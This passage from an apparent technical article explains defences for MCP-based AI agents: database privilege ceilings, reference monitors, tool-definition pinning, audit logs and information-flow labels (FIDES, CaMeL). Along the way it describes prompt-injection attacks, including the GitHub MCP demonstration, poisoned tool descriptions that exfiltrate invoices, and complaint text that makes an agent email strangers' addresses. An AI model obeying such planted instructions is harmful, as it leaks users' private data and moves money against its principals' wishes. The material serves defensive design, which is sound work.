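The researchers then tried to test MAP on the 254 public servers. Only 123 would run, since many of the others had incomplete code or needed software or services that weren't available. The researchers gave each server the lowest ceiling that covered the operations in its code, then injected operations above that ceiling. MAP blocked the injected operations, and the legitimate ones they tried still worked. In one attack they had built, misleading text made a reporting server delete a table of users' names and email addresses. With a `READONLY` ceiling, the report still worked and the deletion failed.

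MAP added 28 microseconds to the average query, or 4.4%. The slowest queries were delayed more, with 99th-percentile latency rising by 725 microseconds, or 39.6%. Median throughput fell by 13.6%, from 1,418 to 1,225 queries a second. Maya wouldn't notice either delay, since a model typically takes far longer to produce a tool call. The lost throughput would matter more for a busy server handling many agents at once.

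These tests show that MAP enforces its three classes, but the classes leave many kinds of access uncontrolled. MAP doesn't control which rows or columns a server reads, so a `READONLY` server with a broad account could read every card number. A server that only needs to add refunds gets the `WRITE` ceiling, which also lets it delete them. All users of one server process share its ceiling, so MAP can't distinguish Maya from her supervisor.

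The first command word also doesn't reliably show whether a query only reads data. A `SELECT` query that calls a function with side effects counts as reading, which is the problem described in OSV's advisory. The check can also block queries that only read data. Analysts often start longer queries with `WITH`, and a `READONLY` server couldn't run them under MAP's rule for unknown words.

The prototype's coverage is also narrow. It is designed for an MCP server and database on the same host, which rules out many cloud databases. It parses one type of query message for MySQL and one for PostgreSQL, and leaves other messages to the database's own checks. Many programs send queries in other message types, particularly when they keep the values separate from the SQL. Encryption between the server and the database would probably be a problem too, because MAP has to read the message as the process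 sends it.

### One minimal account per server

Ma and colleagues call a separate account with minimal privileges for each server "a strong baseline", and AWS recommends one for its PostgreSQL server. This is the better starting point for the shop. The database can let an account add refunds but not delete them, and can restrict it to certain columns and rows. This approach also works when the database is on another machine, and with every type of query message.

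Giving each server its own account means that a company with 20 servers has to create 20 accounts, decide what rights each needs and keep 20 passwords safe. The company may also depend on servers from other companies that expect one existing connection string. MAP could help there by letting an administrator restrict one server without changing the account it shares with the others. It can also serve as a second barrier if somebody gives an account too many rights by mistake. It is unclear how much MAP would add to well-configured accounts, because the experiments concentrated on servers with broad credentials and didn't compare the two approaches.

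The hardcoded passwords are another reason to start with the accounts. Someone who finds a password in a public repository can try to connect from another program, which MAP doesn't monitor. That person can read northern orders and contact details if the password belongs to `support_north`, and can access the whole database if it belongs to a superuser.

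## What permission checks guarantee, and on what assumptions

The shop runs permission checks in its gateway, its refund server and its database for the same purpose. Whatever the model does, nothing should happen to the shop's data or money outside the set of things the shop permits. Unlike an instruction to the model, a check can rule out a bad call, but only if several other things are true. Written as an argument:

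1. Every path to the data and the money passes through a check.
2. The check receives the true principal and the true arguments of each call.
3. Each tool does what its definition says and nothing else.
4. The policy allows only what the owner wants to allow.

Therefore every effect is one the owner wants to allow.

None of these premises is about the model, so the conclusion holds even if injected text has completely misled it. If any premise is false, the shop again depends on the model behaving well.

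*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a version of this claim for agents that test websites for security holes. The contract limits which sites the agent may contact, what it may do there, how many requests it may make and where it may send its findings. The proof starts with an empty history of actions, which breaks no rule. The monitor then allows an action only if it satisfies every rule given the history so far, and a refused action leaves the history unchanged. The history therefore complies after every step, whichever actions the agent attempts.

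The researchers used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Lean can't check whether a company's system sends every action through the monitor.

### The reference monitor

This kind of argument goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data or a program against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every attempt, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

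Anderson used a Honeywell computer as an example of a system whose monitor was far too large to test completely. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran without that restriction. The operating system therefore had to count as part of the monitor, and it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

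An MCP gateway can meet Anderson's requirements if the company sets it up carefully. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gateway called ARM that is the only route between the client and the server. ARM runs in a separate process so that the agent can't change its rules, and each layer of rules makes predictable decisions, so people can test each layer separately. A check that relies on a language model's judgment, such as MetaPermit's, can't fully meet the testing requirement, because nobody can test the model's answer to every possible input.

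### Which rules a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Even a perfect monitor of this kind can use only what has happened so far in the current run, so it can't enforce rules that depend on what will happen later or what would have happened in a different run.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a certain bad step never happens. More exactly, every run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

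"Refunds on an order never exceed its price" is a safety property. The second $40 refund on the $60 coat violates it at a definite step, which the monitor can refuse. Such a rule can depend on past actions, as this one depends on earlier refunds. Basin et al. (2012) count history-based access rules among those a monitor can enforce. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. To enforce that rule, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read one.

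The rule "every customer with a valid complaint eventually gets a refund" isn't a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the refund could still come tomorrow, so no step ever breaks the rule and the monitor has nothing to refuse. If the rule sets a deadline of 14 days, a violation happens at a definite time, but the monitor still can't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing.

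Rules about information flow, which govern how data from one source can influence what is sent elsewhere, also fall outside this class. The monitor observes only one run of the program, but whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different.

A monitor that can add actions as well as block them can enforce somewhat more. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes such a monitor for MCP, which can add a request for the user's confirmation before a risky call. The shop could likewise have ordinary software issue overdue refunds, though that software would be doing part of the agent's job.

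Schneider's result implies that if a request has to pass two monitors, the system obeys the rules of both, so the shop can safely add database limits to its gateway rules. It also implies that a monitor that refuses every request satisfies every safety property, so the shop still has to measure how much legitimate work its checks allow.

### The most a misled agent can pay out

A guarantee of this kind lets the shop work out its worst case in advance. Suppose the policy allows at most $100 per refund and 20 refunds a day. An agent that obeys an attacker completely can then pay out at most

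20 × $100 = $2,000 a day

Without the count, the limit per refund does not cap the total. An agent that made one $100 refund every second would pay out $8.64 million in a day. The shop's separate limit on each order would eventually stop it, but with 5,000 recent orders the shop could still lose $500,000.

The $2,000 bound depends on how the shop counts refunds. If each clerk has a separate allowance and the same injected text reaches the agents of 200 clerks, the bound is $400,000 a day. If the count restarts at midnight, an agent can make 20 refunds just before and 20 just after, paying out $4,000 within minutes. Counting refunds over the previous 24 hours prevents this. The bound also grows each day the attack goes unnoticed, reaching $14,000 after a week.

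The bound doesn't cover all the harm a misled agent can do. It leaves out any fee the payment provider may charge for each refund. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, account for fees in an example with a €2,000 travel budget by counting each booking at the most it could cost, fees included. The bound also doesn't cover customer data the agent might expose, which has no fixed price. And once a misled agent has used up the day's 20 refunds, customers who are owed money have to wait.

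### Paths that bypass the check

Designers can easily overlook a path that needs a permission check. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an experimental operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel. An earlier version of the paper claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated", but the author has since withdrawn that claim. The checks cover MCP tools and the functions that agents normally call, but six paths through lower-level system calls had no check yet. The author looked for these gaps and disclosed them, but a company may learn of gaps in its own system only after an incident.

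The shop's most likely gap is that Maya's agent could connect to the database without making an MCP call, if it can run commands on her computer and finds a database password there. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors for tool calls cover only the actions an agent declares. It proposes running the agent in an isolated environment where everything that enters or leaves must pass through a check.

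The shop can do something similar by blocking the agent's network access to the database and keeping the password on the server. It should then try to reach the database from the agent's environment without going through the gateway. Better rules can't replace this test. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) proposes detailed conditions for releasing high-risk actions, but it assumes that no other paths exist, which each deployment has to ensure.

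Inspecting every new tool in advance isn't a complete answer either. David and colleagues show that if tools can run arbitrary programs, no procedure can always tell from a tool's code whether the tool would ever attempt a forbidden action. Such a procedure could also decide whether any given program ever stops (the halting problem), which is known to be impossible. Inspection can still find many harmful tools, but the company should also run new tools where their actions must pass a check.

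### What the check knows about the request

Anderson's design assumes that the system reliably identifies every user at all times. A shared service account breaks this assumption.

Encryption can also hide the arguments. Suppose an agent may read a website but not change anything on it. A check in the operating system can identify which site the agent contacts, but not whether an encrypted request reads or writes. David and colleagues explain that the check therefore has to happen before encryption, for example in the tool that prepares the request.

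Redirects cause a similar problem. An allowed request to one site may return an instruction to go to another, and a check that looked only at the original address would miss this. In David and colleagues' example, the monitor treats following the redirect as a new request and refuses it because the second site is outside the contract.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each action together with its arguments and the principal's authenticated identity. For web requests, the monitor can also add the credential after allowing the action. If the agent never holds the credential, it can't get one request approved and then use the credential for another.

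### Tools that change after approval

A company approves a tool based on what it does and how its definition describes it, and either can change after approval. Microsoft (2026) described this danger in June with a scenario set in a finance department. Microsoft says attackers use such techniques but names no affected company.

The department's agent helps analysts with suppliers' invoices. One of its tools, on another company's MCP server, checks bank details. The department approves the server without a separate security review. Later, an update to the server adds hidden instructions to the tool's description but doesn't change the tool's name or the summary users see. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gives a normal answer but also follows the hidden instructions, collecting unpaid invoices and sending them with its next request to the tool.

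Every permission check could work correctly here. The analyst is allowed to read the invoices and the agent is allowed to call the tool, so if the policy doesn't restrict what the agent can put into the call, the call breaks no rule.

The company can detect the changed description by pinning it. When an administrator approves a tool, the gateway stores a hash of the complete definition. Each time the server sends its tool list, the gateway checks that

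SHA-256(current definition) = SHA-256(approved definition)

If the two hashes differ, the gateway blocks the tool until someone approves the new version. The hash should cover the input schema as well as the main description. *MCP-38*, a catalog of threats to MCP systems (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), notes that the descriptions of individual arguments can also contain text that influences the model.

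Shen and colleagues note that MCP requires neither cryptographic proof of a server's identity nor a way to verify that its content is unchanged. They recommend signed definitions and software packages identified by a hash of their contents. These methods protect against different changes:

| Defense | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned definition | Any change to the tool's name, description or input schema | New behavior behind the same definition |
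| Pinned software package | Any change to the code of a server the company runs itself | Changes on a server that another company runs |
| Signed definition | Changes by someone without the publisher's key | Harmful changes by the publisher or by someone who stole the key |
| Renewed approval | Harmful changes that the reviewer recognizes | Harmful changes that the reviewer overlooks |

In Microsoft's scenario, the update comes from a developer of the server, who might be able to give it a valid signature, so checking signatures might not stop it. A pinned definition would stop the new text from reaching the model. Microsoft recommends reviewing such changes as strictly as changes to the agent's own instructions. An administrator is better placed to review them than Maya, who would see one more prompt in the middle of her work.

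A company that runs a server for others can also change its code without changing the tool's definition. The bank-details tool could start passing on everything it receives, and a hash of its definition would not reveal this. The finance department can limit the damage by allowing only the supplier's name and account number in calls to that tool, or prevent such changes by running a pinned version itself.

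A tool can also misreport its effects by accident. If the refund server records $40 but the payment provider sends $80, later checks will rely on an incorrect running total. Ciliberto and colleagues call the required match between records and the world "fidelity". Comparing the refund table with the provider's statements would reveal such errors, but only after the money has been sent.

### When the rules don't match the owner's intention

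A check enforces the rules as somebody wrote them. Ciliberto and colleagues use the term adequacy for the requirement that following the rules really gives the protection the owner wants. For a budget, the connection is simple:

actual spending ≤ recorded commitments ≤ budget

If the records are faithful, actual spending is no more than recorded spending. The check keeps recorded spending within the budget, so actual spending stays within it too. This doesn't prove that a budget is the protection the owner needs. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an agent that optimizes within the rules will exploit the differences between the rules and the intention behind them.

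Their own system replaces detailed rules about calls with statements of what must remain true, such as that spending stays within the budget. Before each call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps these statements true, and a small program checks the proof. The owner therefore no longer has to foresee every harmful combination of calls, but still has to write the right statements. The agent may struggle to find proofs for complicated tasks, and the work so far covers one agent under one contract.

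Intentions that depend on the situation are harder to write down. An injected $40 refund on order 1050 follows all the shop's standing rules, though nobody at the shop wants it. *Kairos* argues that a monitor that can only allow or refuse will block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. It therefore also lets the monitor hold an uncertain action while the agent continues provisionally. If the monitor later refuses the action, it has to tell the agent, which might otherwise continue as though the action had happened.

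The shop could hold any refund that doesn't belong to the complaint Maya has open, and let her cancel it before the end of the day. Refunds can wait a few hours, but this wouldn't work for order lookups, because Maya needs the answer immediately.

### Records of who authorized an action

Records help with some rules that a monitor can't enforce. No check can make the agent pay every valid refund, but a nightly search of the records can list customers still waiting for one. If one of the assumptions fails, the records also show what went wrong.

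A useful record of a $40 refund on the coat might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:12:31Z",
  "trace": "7c0e5a1f9b3d42688e14d2a6b05f93c1",
  "principal": "maya",
  "actor": "support-agent",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "definition": "sha256:9c1e...",
  "arguments": { "order": "1042", "amount": 40 },
  "facts": { "region": "north", "days_since_payment": 7, "refunded_so_far": 0 },
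  "policy_version": "refunds-17",
  "rule": "clerk-refunds",
  "decision": "allow",
  "approval": { "by": "maya", "request": "sha256:51d0..." },
  "result": "payment-88213"
}
```

Several people may share responsibility for this refund. `principal` identifies the person the agent acted for, and `approval` shows who confirmed this exact request. An investigator can use `rule` and `policy_version` to find out who wrote the standing permission. Facts such as `refunded_so_far` matter because they change. If the shop later discovers two refunds on one order, this field shows whether the check had the right total each time.

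The server should record the decision before it pays and add the result afterwards, so that a crash can't leave a payment without a record. It should also record refusals, since a series of them may be the first sign of an attack. It shouldn't record the access token, because someone who can read the log could use it.

Even this record doesn't show that Maya wanted the refund, because the agent might have acted on text in a complaint. Only the host has the conversation, so the investigator also needs the host's log and a way to match its entries to the server's.

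The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now helps with the matching by specifying where a request carries its trace identifier and what the fields are called (`traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`). The fields follow W3C Trace Context, an existing web standard. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026), one trace can follow a tool call from the host through the client and server to whatever the server calls next. The names apply when software passes on a trace, but nothing ensures that every program does. The client can put any value in the trace identifier, so it is not evidence of authority. The server should take the principal from the access token it has checked.

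*The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe, September 2026) credits MCP with better central access control but criticizes its lack of built-in standards for tracing and logging. The shared trace fields address part of this criticism. But they don't define an audit record, so each company must decide which principals, rules, facts and approvals to record, how long to keep them and who may read them.

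The July release of MCP deprecated its Logging feature (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though the feature will keep working for at least twelve months. Its removal matters little for audits, because it only carries log messages from the server to the client. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends replacing it with OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting traces and logs, or with a program's ordinary error output.

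The same release removed sessions, so a server can no longer use MCP's session identifier to group the calls of one task. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) explains that each request now carries the protocol metadata that client and server used to exchange once at the start. A server can therefore write a complete record of a call without looking up an earlier message.

The company must also protect the records from changes. ARM links them in a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before it:

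hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

If someone changes the amount in an old record, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the shop should regularly copy the latest one to a system that this person can't change.

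## Data leaks built from permitted operations

A complete and unaltered log can record a data leak in which the decision on every call was `allow`. Suppose the shop gives Maya's agent two more tools. `read_complaint` opens a customer's message, and `send_reply` emails an answer to that customer. In the complaint about the coat, the customer has added text telling the agent to include other customers' orders and addresses in its answer. If the model follows it, the agent makes three calls:

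| Call | Why the check allows it |
|---|---|
| `read_complaint` for the coat | Clerks handle complaints |
| `search_orders` for recent northern orders | Maya may read orders from her region |
| `send_reply` to the customer who complained | Clerks answer customers |

Every check works as intended, but the customer Maya is helping still receives the names and addresses of strangers. The database returns only northern orders, the reply goes to that customer, and no money moves.

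A task permission limited to order 1042 would have blocked the second call. But if Maya had asked whether other customers had the same trouble with the coat, the task would have required the other orders, and a correct permission would have had to allow all three calls.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together make such theft possible: the agent has access to private data, it reads content in which an attacker can place instructions, and it can communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The last condition is easy to meet by accident, because data can leave in the URL of an image that a tool loads or a link that the user clicks.

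None of the shop's three tools is dangerous alone. But users routinely combine tools from several servers in one conversation, so the Model Context Protocol's maintainers treat risk as a property of the session. The shop might carefully review and approve an order server in March and a mail server in May without anyone reviewing the two together.

Better models make the theft less likely but haven't ruled it out. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test by the security company Gray Swan in which all 13 frontier models tested complied with some of the 272,000 attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Willison is also unimpressed by products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which would be a failing grade in web security, and advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid all three conditions at once. That is sound advice for someone choosing tools for a laptop, but it doesn't help the shop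 much, because answering a complaint involves all three: reading a stranger's message, looking up an order and writing back.

### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the combination in real software. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, using an account with a public repository and several private ones. They planted instructions in an issue (such as a bug report) in the public repository, where anyone can open one. The user only asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The information included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

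The researchers reported that the tools were trustworthy and the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server. The NSA, however, described the case as involving malicious or compromised tools. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then very new. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

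The researchers recommend a rule that compares calls with one another: an agent may use only one repository per session. A gateway can enforce this easily, since it only has to remember which repository came first. The rule would have stopped this leak, but it would also stop a developer's agent from copying a fix between two of the developer's own projects. (Invariant Labs offers a product that enforces such rules.)

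GitHub (2025) took a narrower step that August and began scanning MCP calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This catches leaked passwords but does not cover other confidential data, such as salaries.

### Information flow and noninterference

The owner of those repositories wants nothing private to influence anything public. Limiting each session to one repository roughly approximates this rule about information flow. The computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer formally defined such rules in 1982, using the term noninterference.

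For the shop, let p be everything the complaining customer may know, such as the complaint and the customer's own order. Let s be the other customers' data, and out(p, s) everything the complaining customer can observe. Noninterference requires that

out(p, s) = out(p, s′) for every p, s and s′

Under this requirement, the reply about the coat must stay exactly the same if the shop replaces all the other customers' orders with different ones. The leak above violates the requirement because the reply would then contain different addresses.

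A rule that checks each call separately can't always determine whether a reply leaks data. Suppose the agent replies "Yes" to a customer. The reply is harmless if the customer asked whether a refund has gone through, but if they asked whether a neighbor had bought the same coat, it reveals the neighbor's purchase. The tool, recipient and text are identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what the agent would have sent if the neighbor's record had been different, which is why Schneider concluded that a monitor that observes single runs can't enforce information-flow policies.

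A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule by recording what the agent has read and blocking a message whenever any of that data isn't meant for the recipient. This will also block some harmless messages.

### How labels spread

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this approach in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Every piece of data gets two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, and the integrity label records whether an attacker could have written it. When the agent produces something from x and y, the result may go only to people who may read both:

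readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The result counts as trusted only if both x and y are trusted. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a model used, so by default its output gets the combined label of everything it has read.

Say the coat's buyer is called Ana, and order 1050 belongs to Ben. The labels might develop like this:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the conversation |
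|---|---|---|
| Maya makes her request | trusted, anyone | trusted, anyone |
| The agent reads Ana's complaint | untrusted, {Maya, Ana} | untrusted, {Maya, Ana} |
| It reads order 1042 | trusted, {Maya, Ana} | untrusted, {Maya, Ana} |
| It reads order 1050 | trusted, {Maya, Ben} | untrusted, {Maya} |

Under FIDES's two basic policies, the agent may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers, and it may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision is based on trusted data. The agent can still reply to Ana after the third step but not after the fourth, even if the reply doesn't mention Ben. The theft therefore fails even if the planted text has completely misled the model.

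The same policy also prevents accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent handles unanswered emails for a user called Alex. One email, from Priya, contains early sales figures. In another, Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, asks about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex is left on the list of readers, so the agent can't answer Marco without approval.

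Under the second policy, the agent isn't much use to the shop's support clerks. Once it opens the complaint, its conversation is untrusted, and the policy blocks every refund, including the $40 that Ana is owed.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Both of the best-known systems avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. They build on a pattern in which a second, quarantined model reads the text but has no tools.

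CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the whole plan first. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) explains that its planner works from the user's request alone, and that the rest of the system can then call tools only along the planned paths. For the coat, a plan might look like this:

```python
complaint = read_complaint("current")
order = search_orders("1042")
problem = ask_reader("What is wrong with the coat?", complaint)
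send_reply(order.customer, compose(problem, order.status))
```

`ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. Text planted in the complaint can make the model return a false description of the problem, but the text can't add a step that reads order 1050, because the plan was finished before any model processed the complaint. CaMeL runs the plan in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before `send_reply` runs, the interpreter checks that Ana may receive both parts of the message.

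The planner has to foresee every path a task might take. That's manageable for a refund but much harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the method to such agents, and its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The method can't handle a request to "do whatever this email asks", because the plan depends on text that the planner isn't allowed to see.

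FIDES lets the planner continue step by step. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data. It can also open the variable, but then the conversation's label becomes more restrictive, as in the table above.

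A middle option is for the planner to ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. It might ask whether the customer wants money back and accept only true or false. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy can let such an answer influence a consequential action because it carries at most one bit, too little to hold an instruction. A planted sentence could change the answer from false to true and get Ana a refund she isn't owed on order 1042, but it couldn't make the agent refund order 1050.

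### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in May 2025 on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Progent's developers also used. With GPT-4o as the model and no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none did. This table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
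| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The middle row shows how the spread of labels affects an agent that reads everything directly. Hiding data in variables recovers part of the loss in three of the four settings. It increased the loss in the travel tasks because GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other losses won't disappear with a better model, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

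The researchers arrived at zero successful attacks against FIDES with checks after reading the logs and reclassifying three that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successful. Across all the systems they tested, the cases they excluded included attacks that only changed the wording of a message and actions that the policy permitted. They also labeled as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A company doesn't know which fields attackers will use, so it would have to label more data as untrusted, which would leave the agent able to complete fewer tasks, or risk missing some of those fields.

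*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group at Microsoft, instead compares agents by how often they have to ask a person for approval, since companies usually make even an unprotected agent ask before each consequential step. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed, the same agent with labels needed 32, and FIDES needed 19. The new system, Prudentia, tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

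Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once and avoid ten separate prompts, but everything in the email then counts as trusted, including any line the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users approve what the task needs and stop what an attacker planted, but Anthropic's study of approval prompts gives little reason to expect that.

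*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, independently tested CaMeL in June with newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. At most a few percent of attacks succeeded. With every model, the agents left at least a third of ordinary tasks unfinished, although GPT-4o-mini does that even without a defense. Results on AgentDojo may be too favorable to defenses in general. When Li and colleagues moved from AgentDojo to AgentDyn, whose tasks are less predictable, the GPT-4o agent completed far fewer tasks with each defense they tested than with none.

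### Labels on MCP tool results

CaMeL and FIDES need labels on the data that tools return, but MCP has no standard field for them. Its existing annotations describe a tool before it is called, so they can't distinguish a call that reads a public repository from a call that reads a private one.

Microsoft and GitHub have built a prototype that uses `_meta`, a part of MCP messages reserved for extra information. A result that contains text from a private repository's issue might carry this label:

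```json
{
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": { "integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "private" }
    }
  }
}
```

GitHub's MCP server can send such labels if the client asks for them, and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot has experimental support for tracking them. In Microsoft's version of the GitHub attack, the planted issue marks the conversation as untrusted and the private files mark it as private. A policy then stops the agent from posting in public if its conversation has both labels. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption.

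Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed making labels part of the standard. Their Specification Enhancement Proposal, SEP-1913, would add trust and sensitivity labels to tool results, with rules for combining them. According to a blog draft from the Model Context Protocol (2026), a session's sensitivity could rise but never fall, a warning flag on any result would stay on for the whole session, and the list of sources would keep growing.

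The proposal has not become part of MCP. In April 2026, the charter of MCP's annotations group listed it as a draft and listed whether labels on results belong in the protocol as an open question. The proposal is also not on MCP's list of accepted and final proposals, which has entries up to October 5. Until it is adopted, a server and a client have to agree on labels privately, and other clients will ignore them.

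A company that doesn't want to wait can keep the labels in its gateway. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, which labels each tool as reading or writing data of high or low confidentiality and tracks the level of the session. In the GitHub case, the session becomes public when the agent reads the public issues, and SAMOS blocks a later attempt to read a private repository. Microsoft's policy would allow that read and block the post. SAMOS needs no change to the agent, but labeling whole tools is coarse. One GitHub tool reads files from both public and private repositories, so Ntousakis suggests splitting it in two or having it report which kind it has just read.

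### Who writes the labels

Somebody has to decide what each label should be, and the choice is not always obvious. The documentation of GitHub's labeling code on pkg.go.dev explains the labels for each tool. Files in a public repository are untrusted because outsiders can contribute to them, while files in a private one are trusted because only collaborators can. The list of a public repository's collaborators is private because only people with write access can see it. According to the documentation, issues are always untrusted, even in private repositories, but Microsoft's article describes issues from private repositories as trusted. Both treat issues in public repositories, such as the one that carried the attack in the GitHub demonstration, as untrusted.

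If a search returns results from several repositories and one is private, GitHub's code deliberately labels the whole result private. Once the items are together in the agent's conversation, the model can copy any of them anywhere, so the system could not enforce a separate label for each item.

The labeling work also grows with the number of tools. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a simple scheme from Tim Kellogg, who marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted text and blue if it can do something critical, and avoids using both colors together. Kellogg used a spreadsheet and a language model to label about 200 tools.

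Even the shop's order records, which the table above treats as trusted, probably contain a delivery note that the customer typed. If the shop labels the whole record trusted, Ana can put her instructions in that note instead of in the complaint. If it labels the whole record untrusted, the agent can't rely on the price. The shop therefore has to label each field separately, for every tool that returns it.

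For some uses, a simpler answer is to keep untrusted text out altogether. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes this for automated work on repositories. A maintainer sets a minimum level of trust, and the agent never sees comments below it unless a maintainer gives them a thumbs-up. This works for an agent that tidies code, but not for one that handles complaints, because it has to read messages from strangers. GitHub Next also tracks data from private repositories but doesn't yet stop it from leaking.

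### What labels don't track

Even with perfect labels, some data could still leak. Suppose Maya tells the agent to send Ana a voucher if Ben's order came to more than $500. The voucher is the same for everyone and contains none of Ben's data, but Ana learns something about Ben's order by receiving it. This is an implicit flow, in which information leaks through whether an action happens.

The ordinary agent with labels would block the voucher, because its whole conversation carries Ben's label. Systems that hide data in variables and let the planner see short answers can fail to track that data. Costa and colleagues therefore prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It rules out copying secret data into a public place, but someone who watches the order of the agent's calls may still infer a little about the data. They consider noninterference too restrictive, since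 it would essentially forbid any public output after the agent has read anything secret. Their model also excludes timing.

How much "a little" amounts to depends on how often an attacker can ask. One true-or-false answer divides a group of customers in two at best, so finding one person among N takes

log₂ N

answers, rounded up. For 5,000 customers that is 13. A company that lets short answers escape the labels should therefore count them, as it counts refunds.

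*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) shows that attackers can exploit an agent's behavior without planting any instructions. In one attack, an outsider asks the agent to clean up a shared page that mixes real and invented details about someone. The agent refuses to change the real details, which reveals which ones they are. With live Gmail and Notion accounts connected through MCP, this attack leaked 34.7% of the details despite an earlier defense that relies on a model's judgment.

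Their own system, FLOWSEAL, runs outside the agent's model and checks every write and share. It reduced the leak to zero. In their wider tests, it let through at most 3.3% of the protected details and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%. To recognize a reworded secret, FLOWSEAL needs a separate model to compare the message with the protected records. That model is harder to mislead because it doesn't see the agent's conversation, but it can still misjudge. Shim and colleagues also didn't test prompt injection, so their results don't replace those of FIDES.

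### A refund to the wrong customer

Flow control guards against data going to the wrong place and attackers influencing decisions, but an agent can also cause harm by making a mistake. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious payment. Costa and colleagues saw FIDES change the password after looking only at the payments' dates and amounts, which counted as trusted, while the descriptions stayed hidden in variables. The model judged a large payment suspicious without checking what it was for. The policy permitted the password change because no untrusted text had influenced it.

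Something similar can happen at the shop. Suppose Ana calls about her coat, and Maya asks the agent to refund her $40 but gives only Ana's surname. Ben has the same surname and also bought a coat last week, and the agent picks his order, 1050. The amount is under $100 and less than the coat's price, and the order is recent, from the north and not yet refunded. Maya's request and the order fields the agent used are trusted, and nothing private leaves the shop. Every check described so far can allow this refund, because the only thing wrong with it is that Maya meant Ana.

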